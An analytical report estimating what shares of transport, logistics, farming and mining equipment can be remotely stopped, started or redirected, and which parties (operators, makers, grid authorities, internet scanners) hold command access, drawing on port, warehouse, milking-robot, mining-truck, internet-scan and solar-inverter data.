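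On 11 September 2001, American air traffic controllers cleared the country's airspace of about 4,500 aircraft in a little over two hours by instructing pilots to land. This was one of the largest remote stops in the history of transport when measured by influence, but its remote actuation share was zero because the controllers had no way to bring the aircraft down if the pilots refused.

Air traffic controllers working from a remote tower may switch the runway lights, but they still can't fly the planes. Cameras and microphones at the airport send them pictures and sound, and they talk to pilots as they would from a tower at the airport. Örnsköldsvik in Sweden began using a remote tower in 2015, and London City Airport moved its controllers to a site in Hampshire in 2021.

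Drones are operated remotely, though not always from off site. Under the standard American rule for small commercial drones, the pilot or an observer has to keep the aircraft in sight, which usually puts someone near the work. Delivery drones can fly farther with special approval. Zipline, an American company, had completed a million deliveries by 2024 with aircraft that fly themselves under remote supervision. People still pack the parcels and prepare many of the aircraft for flight.

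Uncrewed cargo planes remain experimental. In 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine plane often used for small freight, for about 12 minutes with nobody on board. A pilot supervised it from a control centre about 50 miles away. Ordinary airliners and large freighters carry pilots, and a ground controller can't start, stop or redirect the planes without them.

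### Container ports

The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted 53 automated container terminals in 2021, about 4% of the world's container terminals. China has built more since then, and its officials put the country's total at about 50 in 2025, although some of those terminals handle coal or ore. The current share of the world's container terminals that are automated is not known, either by number or by capacity.

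The two shares can differ a lot because automated terminals are often very large. The fourth phase of Shanghai's Yangshan port is only one of more than a thousand terminals worldwide, but it can handle about 6.3 million standard containers a year, equal to roughly 0.7% of the containers that pass through the world's ports.

The definition of automation matters even more. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that all ten of the largest American container ports used some automation, such as gates that read a truck's identity. Only a few had terminals where machines stacked containers by themselves. Counting ports with any automation would give a share of 100%, while counting terminals with automated stacking would give a small fraction.

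In a highly automated terminal, an operator watches a ship-to-shore crane on camera from a desk and takes over the difficult parts of each lift. Driverless vehicles carry each container to the yard, where automatic cranes stack it. Rotterdam has had ship-to-shore cranes with no operator in the cab since 2015. The control room is usually inside the terminal or close by, so these cranes don't necessarily count as remotely operable.

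Much of the remaining manual work is on the ship's deck and the quay beside it. Dockworkers release the steel rods that hold the containers down on deck. Others on the quay remove the twistlocks, heavy metal connectors that join the corners of stacked containers. Someone also has to plug in the refrigerated containers. A remote operator can stop a crane mid-shift, but work on a newly arrived ship can't start without these workers.

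A terminal can be halted without stopping its cranes. In November 2023 the port company DP World disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet after detecting an intrusion. The terminals handled about 40% of the country's container trade. For about three days trucks could not collect or deliver containers, and about 30,000 containers piled up. The incident shows how much freight depends on the systems that control the gates, but it doesn't directly measure remote actuation, because the company cut a connection rather than sending a command to a machine.

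### Warehouses

The logistics company DHL estimated in 2016 that 80% of warehouses had no supporting automation, 15% had mechanical equipment such as conveyors, and 5% were automated. More recently, the market research firm Interact Analysis forecast that 26% of warehouses would have some automation by 2027. The two figures use different definitions, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in automation. Both also count warehouses rather than the goods that pass through them.

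Amazon is the largest known user of warehouse robots. It announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth, with robots at more than 300 sites. It has about 1.5 million employees, or one robot for every 1.5 employees, compared with one for every nine manufacturing employees in South Korea. But most of Amazon's robots are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts, so the International Federation of Robotics would not count them as industrial robots.

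In a typical Amazon warehouse with shelf-carrying robots, a robot drives under a shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the right item and puts it in a bin. Conveyors move the bin to packing. Central software chooses which shelf each robot carries, so a remote command could stop the flow of goods or send different items to the workstation. But if no worker is there to take the item, the robot can only keep the shelf at the workstation or carry it back.

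Amazon says robots help with about 75% of its deliveries. A delivery counts if a robot did something at some stage, perhaps only moving a shelf, so people may still have handled the order. Robot arms can now pick many kinds of items, but warehouses still rely on people for awkward products, jams and damaged packaging. The share of warehouse throughput that machines handle from the loading dock to the outgoing truck is unknown.

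### Where goods still pass through human hands

Suppose a container of shoes travels from a factory in China to a customer in Ohio:

| Stage | What moves the shoes | What usually needs someone there |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the factory | Truck | Loading the cartons and driving |
| Boarding the ship | Crane, sometimes controlled from a desk | Fitting the twistlocks and rods |
| Crossing the Pacific | Ship | Keeping watch, repairs and mooring |
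| Unloading | Cranes and sometimes driverless vehicles | Releasing the container |
| Going inland | Train | Driving and testing the brakes |
| Sorting | Conveyors and mobile robots | Emptying the container and picking the order |
| Delivery | Van | Driving and carrying the parcel to the door |

The stages work in series, like the steps in a factory, so the ship's need for a crew is enough to keep the start share for the whole journey at zero. Stopping the journey is far easier, because the shoes won't arrive if a dispatcher holds the train or a terminal keeps the container behind its gate.

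Pipelines are the major exception, because oil and gas need no packing or lifting. They carry roughly a fifth of American freight, measured in ton-miles (one ton moved one mile), and railways carry a little over a quarter. These figures allow a rough comparison between the freight someone could halt remotely and the freight they could move remotely.

Assuming every pipeline can be stopped remotely, remote operators could stop about 31% of ton-miles if positive train control covered only 41% of rail traffic, and about 48% if it covered all rail traffic. These figures exclude trucks and barges, which port gates or locks could also hold up. At most about a fifth of freight can move end to end with nobody on site, nearly all of it in pipelines, and the share for goods in boxes is close to zero.

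Pipelines would count for much less if transport were weighted by value added. They move heavy material long distances with few workers, so their share of ton-miles is much larger than their share of the transport sector's value added.

### What can be stopped, started and redirected

| Part of transport and logistics | Stop | Start | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| American freight, by ton-miles | About 31% to 48%, before counting trucks and ships | At most about a fifth, almost all in pipelines | Not known |
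| American rail freight | About 41% of route length, probably more of the traffic | Near 0% | Not known, probably most on main lines |
| Metros | Not known, at least the driverless 9% to 11% | 9% to 11% of line length in 2023 | Not known, at least the driverless 9% to 11% |
| Robotaxis | Not known, probably most | Not known, probably most once charged and on the road | Not known, probably most |
| All road vehicles | Not known | Near 0% | Near 0% |
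| Merchant ships | Not known, probably near 0% outside locks | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Airliners and large cargo aircraft | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Container terminals | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% for a newly arrived ship | Not known |
| Warehouses | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known |
| Whole sector, by value added | Not known | Not known | Not known |

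## How much of farming and mining can be operated remotely?

Almost nobody can start a crop or reopen a mine remotely, because even the most automated farms and mines need people on site for some steps. Other work is already automated or done remotely. Robots milk most of Norway's cows, and operators in a Perth control room run trains and trucks 1,500 km away. Farming has a weight of 5% in the combined share and mining other than oil and gas has 3%, so together they could change it by at most eight percentage points.

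### Automatic steering and driverless tractors

A tractor with automatic steering finds its position by satellite, often to within a few centimetres, and a computer turns the wheels to keep it on a planned line across the field. This avoids gaps and overlaps between passes. Like the thermostat, the steering is automatic but not remote, and the farmer still sits in the cab to watch for obstacles, clear a blocked planter and stop the tractor if something goes wrong.

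*America's Farms and Ranches at a Glance* (2024), from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, reports that 9% of small family farms that harvested crops in 2023 used automatic steering, compared with 52% of midsize ones and 70% of large ones. Equipment that varies the amount of seed, fertiliser or pesticide across a field was less common, used by 5% of small, 32% of midsize and 45% of large farms.

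Counting farms understates how much land is worked with automatic steering. Small family farms (those with a gross income under $350,000 a year) make up 86% of American farms but harvest only 23% of the cropland. Midsize and large family farms harvest 67%, and other farms harvest the remaining 10%. If the farms with automatic steering are about average for their size class, they harvest between 37% and 59% of the country's cropland. Probably almost none of that land is worked by tractors that someone could start from off the farm.

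A broader survey by the USDA's statistics service is even less useful for this purpose. *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (USDA NASS, 2025) finds that 22% of farms used "precision agriculture practices" in 2025. The question's examples include satellite guidance, drones, electronic tagging and robotic milking, so a rancher who tags cattle electronically gives the same answer as a dairy farmer with milking robots.

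In 2022 Deere, an American maker of farm machinery, introduced a tractor that could till a field with nobody aboard. The farmer brings it to the field, sets up the plough, gets out and starts it by swiping on a phone. The tractor uses cameras to detect obstacles, and if it stops, the farmer can check the pictures and decide whether it should continue. The farmer doesn't have to stay at the field, so these commands count as remote actuation, but someone still has to bring the tractor there.

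Makers' counts of connected machines include many that can't be operated remotely. Deere set a goal of 1.5 million connected machines by 2026, but many of these connections carry only readings, such as location, fuel use and crop yield. A maker or dealer can disable some tractors remotely, which counts only towards the stop share. The number of driverless tractors in use is unknown, but it is probably a tiny fraction of the number of connected ones.

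### Irrigation

Irrigation is the part of crop farming most like Seattle's pumping stations. Many large fields have a centre pivot, a long pipe on wheels that turns around a fixed point and sprinkles a circle of land. Farmers have been able to control some pivots by telephone since the early 1990s, and add-on equipment now lets them start and stop pivots of any brand over the internet. On many models they can also change the speed, which changes how much water each part of the field receives.

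The share of American pumps and pivots that accept remote commands is unknown, although the government surveys irrigation in detail. USDA NASS's *2023 Irrigation and Water Management Data Now Available* (2024) counts 212,714 farms with 53.1 million irrigated acres. Farmers filling out the form for USDA NASS's *2023 Irrigation and Water Management Survey* (2023) report how much they spent that year on irrigation computers, control panels, computer-controlled valves and software, and how many acres the spending affected. Their answers would leave out a remotely controlled pivot whose owner bought the controls in 2019, and could include a valve that only follows a timer.

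USDA NASS counted 456,058 irrigation wells, and only 36% had flow meters. At the rest, someone who started a pump from home would need another way to check that water was moving.

Even if all irrigation systems accepted remote commands, they would cover less than a fifth of the cropland that American farmers harvest. Their share of crop value would be larger, because farms with at least some irrigation account for more than half of the country's crop sales.

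### Milking robots

A milking robot is a stall with a mechanical arm that can milk cows without anyone sending a command, even while people are asleep. A cow walks in when she wants to, usually to get feed, and the robot identifies her by her tag. The arm cleans her teats and attaches the milking cups, which come off when the milk stops flowing.

The share of cows that robots milk varies greatly between countries:

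| Country | Date | Milked by robots |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2025 | 67.8% of cows, 69% of delivered milk |
| Denmark | July 2026 | 33.6% of cows, 40.1% of herds |
| Netherlands | 2023 | About 33% of dairy farms |
| United States | 2021 | 6% of milk |

The Norwegian figures come from Mikalsen, Smistad and Roalkvam, in *Statistikksamling fra Ku- og Geitekontrollen 2025*, and the Danish ones from SEGES's *Mælkekvalitet og antal AMS i Danmark* (2026), which covers herds in the national milk-recording scheme. In Denmark, herds with robots are smaller than average, so the share of herds overstates the share of cows. The Dutch figure, from Mons, in *Robot populairst bij nieuwbouw of renovatie*, counts only farms, so it may also overstate the share of cows.

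USDA ERS's *Robotic milking gains ground, especially among midsized dairies* suggests why the American figure is low. The smallest dairies rely on unpaid family labour, so a robot saves them little money. The largest already spend little on labour per unit of milk, and would have to rebuild their milking parlours to use robots. Robots were most common on farms with 150 to 499 cows, but only 13% of those farms used them.

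These figures are an upper limit on how much milking someone could start remotely, since in a conventional parlour a person has to attach the cups. They don't show how many robots accept a start or stop command from off the farm. In Norway, about half of the farms with robots use a system that automatically sends milking data to the national herd records, according to Mikalsen and colleagues, but that link doesn't carry commands to the robots.

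If a milking robot accepts a stop command, that command may halt the whole farm's milking. Norway had 2,571 milking robots on 2,453 farms at the end of 2020, according to Dairy Global's *Nordic region* (2022), so at least 95% of those farms had only one.

### Crop-spraying drones

The Chinese company DJI dominates the market for spraying drones. In April 2026 it announced that farmers in more than 100 countries were using over 600,000 of its agricultural drones (DJI Agriculture, 2026), compared with the roughly 400,000 it reported a year earlier (DJI, 2025). The fleet is clearly big, though these are DJI's own counts, and it has an interest in making the market look large.

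DJI's farm drones have more than 600,000 trained pilots, or about one per drone, according to DroneDJ's *DJI agri drones boom globally, US farmers left behind* (2026). American rules have allowed one pilot to control up to three farm drones since 2024, according to AgNavigator's *DJI drone report* (2025). But each drone still has to land after a short flight so someone can refill the tank and change the battery. The pilot usually stands at the edge of the field, so most spraying with these drones is on-site work done by radio control.

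### Seasons and biology

Even if a farm had driverless machines for every job, a remote operator couldn't start a maize crop in Iowa in January, because the ground is frozen. Farmers there plant in spring and harvest in autumn, and most of what happens in between is growth that no machine controls. More water or fertiliser may increase the harvest, but can't bring it forward by three months.

The annual cycle is clear in American storage data. According to USDA ERS, farms held about 342 million bushels of corn they had not yet priced for sale in September 2023, just before most of the harvest, and 4.7 billion in December. Someone could start a conveyor and move corn out of a bin at any time of year, but once the bins are empty, they can't be refilled with a new crop until the next harvest.

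Livestock output is limited by how quickly animals reproduce and grow. A cow gives milk only after she has calved, and pregnancy takes about nine months. A milking robot can therefore restart milking, but it can't start milk production in a herd that has stopped giving milk. Chickens reach slaughter weight in about six weeks, which is fast for farming but still too slow for a command to have much immediate effect on output.

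Among farms, greenhouses come closest to remote operation. A computer controls the heating, vents, lights and water, and a grower can often change the settings from another town. Warming the air and keeping the lights on longer can shorten the time to harvest somewhat. But people usually still plant the seedlings and pick the crop.

The stop share is also harder to measure for crops because the effect of stopping machines changes with the season. In June a rain-fed wheat field may have no machines running, and the wheat keeps growing without them. If a combine harvester stops in August when rain is coming, the stoppage can matter within days. An annual stop share for crops would have to average over these periods, and its value would depend on whether the analyst weighted them by machine hours or by the value of the crop at risk.

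### Rio Tinto's operations centre in Perth

Rio Tinto has made substantial progress towards running its mines remotely. It coordinates its iron ore mining in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from an operations centre near Perth airport, about 1,500 km to the south. The centre reached full capacity in 2010 with 200 controllers and schedulers and more than 230 planning and support staff, according to *Rio Tinto Launches its Operations Centre* (2010), a notice from AIST, a steel industry association. PACE Today, an Australian trade magazine, later put the staff at over 500 and described fibre-optic links to three ports, with further fibre and satellite links as backup.

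A 2026 job advertisement, Rio Tinto's *Perth based roles*, describes a centre that works around the clock and can operate all the company's autonomous trucks, trains and drills in the region. The division of work is roughly as follows:

| Stage | What controllers in Perth can do | What happens at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling | Supervise the driverless drills that make holes for explosives | Crews load the explosives and clear the area before a blast |
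| Loading | Choose where trucks collect ore | Operators dig the ore, mostly from the cabs of their machines |
| Hauling | Send trucks to a crusher or stockpile, or hold them | Trucks drive themselves, and workers maintain the trucks and roads |
| Crushing | Run the crushers and conveyors | Workers replace worn parts and clear some blockages |
| Rail | Set routes and send trains | Trains drive themselves, and crews inspect and repair the track |
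| Port | Run the machines that empty the wagons and move the ore | Workers maintain the machines and moor the ships |

The trucks normally drive themselves. Software assigns each truck a destination and reserves a stretch of road for it. The truck follows a digital map using satellite positioning, and checks for obstacles with its own sensors. If it stops for a rock on the road, a controller may need to ask someone at the mine to look.

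Rock-breaking involves more direct control. When a boulder is too big for the crusher, a mechanical arm above the opening breaks it up. Rio Tinto describes a trial in which a plant operator in Perth moved the arm himself.

The centre's main purpose is coordination. Before it opened, staff ran most of the operations on site, with separate groups for the plants, railway and ports. Controllers now sit together, so if a wagon-unloading machine at a port is slow, they can hold trains or send ore to a stockpile. They can also redirect ore between mines, trains and stockpiles, and change the blend that a ship receives, within the limits of the ore in the mines.

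Rio Tinto still employs thousands of people in the Pilbara, many of whom fly in for a week or two at a time. The number at the mines on a given day is not known. If the trucks, trains and ports all stopped, operators in Perth could restart many of the machines and stockpiles would keep ore moving for a while, but mining would resume only once people were back at the diggers.

### The driverless railway

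Rio Tinto's trains are a rare example of freight transport that someone can start remotely. In July 2018 a driverless train carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore some 280 km to the port of Cape Lambert, and the company extended driverless operation across its network over the following year. An onboard computer controls the speed and brakes, while controllers in Perth supervise the journey.

These trains need less preparation than ordinary freight trains, because they carry a single cargo back and forth and the wagons can stay coupled while a machine turns them over to empty them. The company also owns the track and shares it with almost nobody, so it doesn't have to fit its trains around passenger services.

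In November 2018, controllers in Perth also stopped a runaway train belonging to BHP, another mining company with a remote operations centre in the city. The driver had got out to inspect the loaded train of 268 wagons when it rolled away, and it travelled about 92 km with nobody aboard. The controllers derailed it by sending a command to a track switch rather than to the train.

### How many haul trucks are driverless?

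The consultancy GlobalData tracks autonomous haul trucks, the large trucks that carry rock and ore around a mine. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 at surface mines in July 2026. Mining Technology, a trade publication, gives the consultancy's figures for the two previous years:

| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
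|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

China accounts for 91% of the increase over those two years. Its fleet grew to almost seven times its size, while the rest of the world's grew by about a fifth. In 2025, Mining Technology reported a forecast of close to 5,000 trucks at the end of 2030, but the count passed that number more than four years early.

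The real number of automated mining trucks in China may be higher than GlobalData's count. The country's coal association expected more than 5,000 by the end of 2025 and 10,000 by 2026, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. EACON, a Chinese supplier of driverless systems, says it alone has delivered more than 3,000, according to the mining magazine Skillings. GlobalData could have missed some trucks, or the association's forecast could have been too optimistic. GlobalData's count could also be too high, because it includes trucks that are ready for autonomous operation but may still have drivers.

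GlobalData's *Global Surface Mining Equipment* estimates that surface mines had 240,313 major machines at the end of 2025, of which 62% were trucks. That is about 149,000 trucks, of which roughly 4% were autonomous or ready to be. Using the coal association's figure of 10,000 for China instead of GlobalData's would raise the share to about 8%. Trucks that carry less than 50 tons make up 36% of all the trucks. If none of the autonomous trucks are that small, GlobalData's count of autonomous and ready trucks is 6% or 7% of the larger ones, depending on whether idle trucks are included.

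These percentages depend on the total number of machines, which is uncertain. A year earlier, GlobalData had put the total at 173,885, with 45% in Asia and the Pacific instead of 60%. Nearly all of the difference is in that region. Mines are unlikely to have bought that many machines in a year, so GlobalData probably found Chinese machines that it had missed before. With the older total, the autonomous share would be about 5% instead of 4%.

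None of these figures shows how many trucks accept commands from off site. Rio Tinto controls its autonomous trucks, which numbered 305 in July 2025, from a centre in another part of the state. A Chinese coal mine may supervise its trucks from a building beside the pit, with no way to send commands from anywhere else. Leaving aside the few trucks that a person drives by remote control, the share that someone could start from off site is therefore at most the autonomous share.

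### Why open pits are easier

Large iron ore pits suit driverless trucks unusually well. The roads are wide and private, the trucks have a clear view of positioning satellites, and each truck repeats a short journey day and night for years. At remote pits in the Pilbara, companies also have to fly in and house their workers, so replacing a driver saves those costs as well as a salary. Open-pit coal mines share many of these conditions, which helps explain why the Baishihu mine in western China has 420 autonomous trucks.

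Underground, satellite signals don't reach the machines and rock blocks radio, so the mine has to install its own positioning and communications and extend them as the tunnels advance. Workers also have to support the roof and load explosives in confined spaces. But remote operation lets an operator move broken rock soon after a blast, before the air is safe to breathe. The operator often sits in a control room on the surface at the mine itself.

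Smaller mines have less money to spend on autonomous and remotely driven equipment. *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025) lists high capital costs, poor connectivity, old systems that don't work with new ones and uncertain returns as reasons for slow adoption, particularly at smaller mines. Machines that were autonomous, remotely driven or ready for autonomous use made up an estimated 4.2% of trucks, drills and underground loaders at mines worldwide. Ten mines had 30% of these machines.

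More than 40 million people, mostly in poorer countries, mine with hand tools or simple machines. They produce perhaps a fifth of the world's gold, and almost none of that work uses equipment that could be operated remotely. The share of mining that can be operated remotely would therefore be lower for the world than for the Pilbara, and the difference would vary by mineral.

### What can be stopped, started and redirected

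For milking, "start" means milking cows that already give milk. For crops and mines, it means starting production after a complete stop.

| Part of farming or mining | Stop | Start | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field crops | Not known | Near 0% | Near 0% within a season, apart from irrigation |
| American irrigation | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Milking in Norway | Not known | At most 69% of milk | Not known |
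| Milking in the United States | Not known | At most 6% of milk in 2021 | Not known |
| Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines | Not known, probably most | Near 0% | Not known, probably most |
| Rio Tinto's Pilbara railway | Not known, probably most | Not known, probably most | Not known, probably most |
| Trucks at the world's surface mines | Not known | At most about 4% to 8% | Not known |
| Mining by hand | Near 0% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
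| All farming | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known |
| All mining except oil and gas | Not known | Not known, probably near 0% | Not known |

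## Who is able to send the commands?

Most machines that accept remote commands accept them from more than one party. For example, the owner, the manufacturer, the installer and a company that trades the electricity may all be able to switch off a home solar system remotely. No official statistics record who can command which machines. Operators can probably command the most equipment, and manufacturers can probably command a large part of Europe's rooftop solar. Equipment that anyone on the internet can reach is the easiest to count, but the counts don't reliably show how much of the economy it runs.

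### Four kinds of access

| Who holds access | Usual route | Example | Typical commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company's own network | Rio Tinto's controllers in Perth | Everything the equipment accepts remotely |
| Maker or service contractor | The maker's server, or a login from the owner | Makers of solar equipment | Software updates, fault-finding, sometimes stopping and restarting |
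| Grid or traffic authority | A dedicated control link | German grid operators, railway dispatchers | Limiting output, setting routes, holding traffic |
| Anyone on the internet | A public internet address | A pump controller behind a mobile modem | Depends on the device and its password |

Operators usually have the widest access because remote control exists mainly for their benefit. Their commands tend to travel over private lines, so nobody outside the company can count the machines that receive them.

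Authorities can usually send only a limited range of commands. Many German grid operators can set a power plant to only a few output levels, and a railway dispatcher can stop a freight train but can't drive it. Traffic authorities mostly operate their own signals, switches, bridges and locks, whereas grid operators also send commands to power plants that other companies own.

Contractors need access to machines to diagnose and repair them, but the machines may keep running when that access is lost. DNV (2025), a Norwegian engineering consultancy, describes cyberattacks on Nordex and Deutsche Windtechnik, two companies that service German wind turbines. Both lost their remote connections to the wind farms, but the farms kept running because neither company operated them.

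Several parties can have access to the same equipment, so their shares can't be added together. Suppose a region has 100 MW of solar capacity, of which owners can stop 90 MW, makers 80 MW and grid operators 60 MW. These figures add up to 230 MW, more than the region has. The capacity that at least one of them can stop is between 90 and 100 MW, and the capacity that all three can stop is between 30 and 60 MW.

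### Scanning the internet for industrial devices

An internet-exposed device is one that answers connection attempts from the public internet. Scanning companies find these devices by sending connection requests to billions of addresses and checking whether any reply matches an industrial protocol, a message format that controllers use. A match shows that something replied in that format, but the companies don't try to operate the machine, so they don't learn whether it would carry out a command.

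Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026), a preview of the scanning company's annual report, puts the average number of exposed industrial hosts in early 2026 at about 134,000, up about 4% from 129,000 in 2024. A host is anything with its own internet address. The United States had more than 40,000, or 32% of the total, and Turkey came second with fewer than 10,000.

About 70% of the hosts were on consumer and mobile networks. Many such devices are in pump houses, substations and remote well sites, where a mobile connection may be the only practical one. The address registration then usually names the phone company instead of the owner, so the scans can show that strangers can reach a device without showing whose it is. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026), which draws on the full report that Censys published in October, says that Verizon's mobile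 network alone had 10% of the exposed hosts and 27.5% of the exposed operator screens.

More than 80% of the hosts also ran an ordinary internet service, such as a web page. A device that offers only a web page could be just as easy to operate remotely, but a scan for industrial protocols would miss it.

Bitsight, the security firm where Umbelino works, found more than Censys did. In 2025 it typically saw about 170,000 addresses a month on 13 protocols. Adding two protocols, one for backup power supplies and one for electricity substations, raised the count to about 180,000.

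### Why the counts differ

The definition of an industrial device can matter far more than a few years of growth. Censys's data alone support at least four totals for 2024:

| What the count includes | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Hosts using one of several common industrial protocols, in April | 106,200 |
| Industrial hosts, as Censys reported them in 2026 | About 129,000 |
| Industrial services, in November | More than 145,000 |
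| Every host that Censys labelled as industrial, in April | 237,200 |

The two April figures come from *It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet* (Kopriva, 2024), and the November figure comes from Censys (2024). The number of hosts rose by 4%, but comparing the 145,000 services of 2024 with the 134,000 hosts of 2026 would make it look as if exposure had fallen by 8%, because one host can run several services.

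Scanners also get different counts for the same protocol. In April 2024, Censys found 54,770 devices using Modbus, a common protocol for sensors and actuators. Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, found 33,036, and the non-profit Shadowserver found about 6,300, according to Kopriva.

The counting period also affects the total. Bitsight counts every address that answers during a month, so a device that changes its address can appear twice. Umbelino writes that industrial devices change addresses often, so he prefers monthly counts to yearly ones. But in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) found that only 28 of 2,623 American controllers made by Rockwell Automation, about 1%, appeared at more than one address in a month.

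Cheek, of the security firm Flare, found that many devices were online only part of the time. A snapshot contained 1,512 hosts and a month of data contained 2,810, so a monthly count can be almost twice a snapshot even if addresses rarely change. Cheek's and Bitsight's findings about addresses could both be right, because Cheek studied one maker's equipment in one country and Bitsight scanned for many kinds worldwide.

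Some of the systems that respond to internet scans aren't industrial equipment. Security researchers set up decoys, computers that imitate controllers, to attract and study attackers. Cheek found 42 supposed controllers in the United States that shared one serial number and ran on rented cloud computers. Removing them and a smaller group of decoys cut the count of one controller family by more than a third. Bitsight filters out the decoys it recognises, and Censys (2026) removed some hosts from its count in August after deciding that they probably weren't real industrial devices.

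Building controls also inflate the totals. About half of Bitsight's addresses use Modbus or Niagara FOX, a system for managing large buildings. Two other protocols on its list, BACnet and KNX, also control heating and lighting. These devices are real and may accept commands, but an office's air conditioning isn't part of manufacturing, energy, transport, agriculture or logistics. We don't know how many of the 180,000 addresses belong to those sectors.

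One site can also have many hosts. The 434 hosts in Cheek's sample formed 285 groups of neighbouring addresses, each probably a separate site. The largest group had 19 hosts. If the same ratio held worldwide, Censys's 134,000 hosts would be at about 88,000 sites. In a larger set of 4,131 hosts, at least 36% were mobile modems with the controller connected behind them. One modem may lead to several controllers, so the host count isn't a count of controllers either.

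Other errors make the counts too low. Scanners can't see devices on a phone company's private network, and they miss equipment that uses a protocol they don't test for. Cheek searched for the protocol used by much older Rockwell controllers and found 41 American hosts, 34 of which were missing from the main data.

Cheek says that four published counts of exposed Rockwell equipment differ by a factor of 2.5. That exaggerates the disagreement, because one count is worldwide and another is from April. The two midsummer counts for the United States were 2,945 and 1,610, which still differ by a factor of 1.8.

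### Why exposure isn't a share

Calculating a share requires a total, and hardly any country knows how many industrial devices it has. For comparison, factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025. If all of Censys's 134,000 hosts were robots, which is far from true, they would be less than 3% of that total.

Umbelino divides each country's exposed addresses by its industrial energy use instead. This ratio can rank countries, but it can't show what share of a country's devices are exposed. It also depends heavily on what a country makes. An aluminium smelter uses about 14 MWh of electricity per tonne, so one that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 7 TWh. If it opened in a country whose industry used 20 TWh a year, the ratio would fall by about a quarter with the same number of exposed addresses.

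Umbelino calls the measure coarse and acknowledges that it makes countries with heavy industry look safer. Another weakness is that the numerator includes office buildings but the denominator leaves out the energy they use.

In his main example, the choice of denominator hardly matters. Bitsight counted about 1,100 exposures in Portugal, which has about 11 million people, and 2,600 in the United Kingdom, which has about 69 million. That is roughly 100 exposures per million people in Portugal and 38 in the United Kingdom, so Portugal also looks more exposed by population, the measure Bitsight used the year before. But both denominators are rough, and neither shows what fraction of either country's equipment is exposed.

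Even a perfect count of devices exposed to the internet would be a poor measure of remote operation, because it would miss equipment that receives commands in other ways. Controllers in Perth can redirect an entire mining network over private links without any truck having a public address, and many German solar plants receive commands as pulses in the power lines. The count would also include devices such as exposed fuel gauges, which may do little more than report how full a tank is.

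The number of exposed devices can fall while remote operation stays the same. If a water company moved 50 pumping stations from public addresses to a private network, 50 hosts would disappear from internet scans, but its operators could still start every pump remotely. Exposure is mainly a measure of security, and attackers used exposed controllers to disrupt American water systems in July 2026.

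### Makers' access to solar plants

Solar power offers the best evidence on makers' access. Every solar plant needs inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that the grid uses. DNV describes who usually has remote access in Europe:

| Party | Plants under 1 MW | Plants over 1 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter maker | Yes | Usually no direct access once the plant is running |
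| Owner | Usually only basic functions | Yes |
| Installer | Usually only to its own installations | No, once the plant is running |
| Aggregator, which operates many plants together | Yes | Yes |
| Grid operator | Usually no direct access | Yes |
| Maintenance company | Often the same as the installer | Yes, usually through the operator |

The makers of small systems often have more access than the owners. The inverter and the owner's app both connect to the maker's server, so the maker decides what the owner and everyone else can do. At a large plant, the operator's own system checks the commands going in and out. The maker still supplies software updates, but it usually can't send commands directly.

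German grid operators are an exception at small plants, because they can also turn down many of those between 100 kW and 1 MW.

ESMC (2025), a lobby group for European solar manufacturers, claims that two Chinese inverter makers, Huawei and Sungrow, control remote access to 168 GW of European solar capacity. ESMC cites DNV as the source for this widely repeated figure, but DNV's figures are for shipments. Between 2015 and 2023, Huawei shipped 114 GW of inverters to Europe and Sungrow shipped 54 GW.

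Inverter shipments overstate the capacity in use. All makers together shipped about 350 GW over those years, but Europe had only 337 GW of solar in 2024, including plants built before 2015. Some of the shipped inverters were probably still in warehouses or had replaced older ones.

Some installed inverters are offline. DNV assumes that 70% of small systems are online, though it thinks the true figure is above 90%. It applies the 70% to all of the manufacturers' sales, including inverters in large plants. On that assumption, the two companies would have access to 118 GW.

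A better estimate leaves out large plants, where inverter makers usually have no direct access. Europe had 216 GW of rooftop solar in 2024. Huawei and Sungrow made 48% of inverters shipped, by capacity. If they have the same share of rooftop systems, and 70% to 90% of those are online, the two companies could reach 73 to 93 GW. The result would be lower if they sell mainly to large plants, or if some connections carry only readings, not commands.

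That is about half of the 168 GW, but it would still be 22% to 28% of Europe's solar capacity. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* reports that, in simulations for the DNV study, an attack on just 3 GW could have significant effects on the European grid. Ryan Davidson, a DNV engineer, said at the study's launch that makers were technically able to do this but were very unlikely to, because it would be "economic suicide".

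Including makers' access also raises the estimate for German solar. Grid operators can remotely stop between 36% and 54% of the country's capacity, which includes none of the 38 GW on buildings in plants of up to 25 kW. If makers can stop 70% of that 38 GW, the share that either a grid operator or a maker could stop rises to between 58% and 77%. If they can stop 90% of it, the share rises to between 65% and 83%. These ranges are less certain than the grid operators' range because they assume that connected inverters will stop when commanded, which nobody has tested across the fleet. Access also varies by country. Lithuania, for example, restricts remote control of inverters, according to IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026).

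### Inverters that stopped working in 2024

In late 2024, some inverters in the United States made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and showed an error message. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised, and the message had appeared automatically on a few devices that were not approved for sale in the United States. Sol-Ark, an American company that sells equipment containing Deye's hardware, said it had no control over what Deye did.

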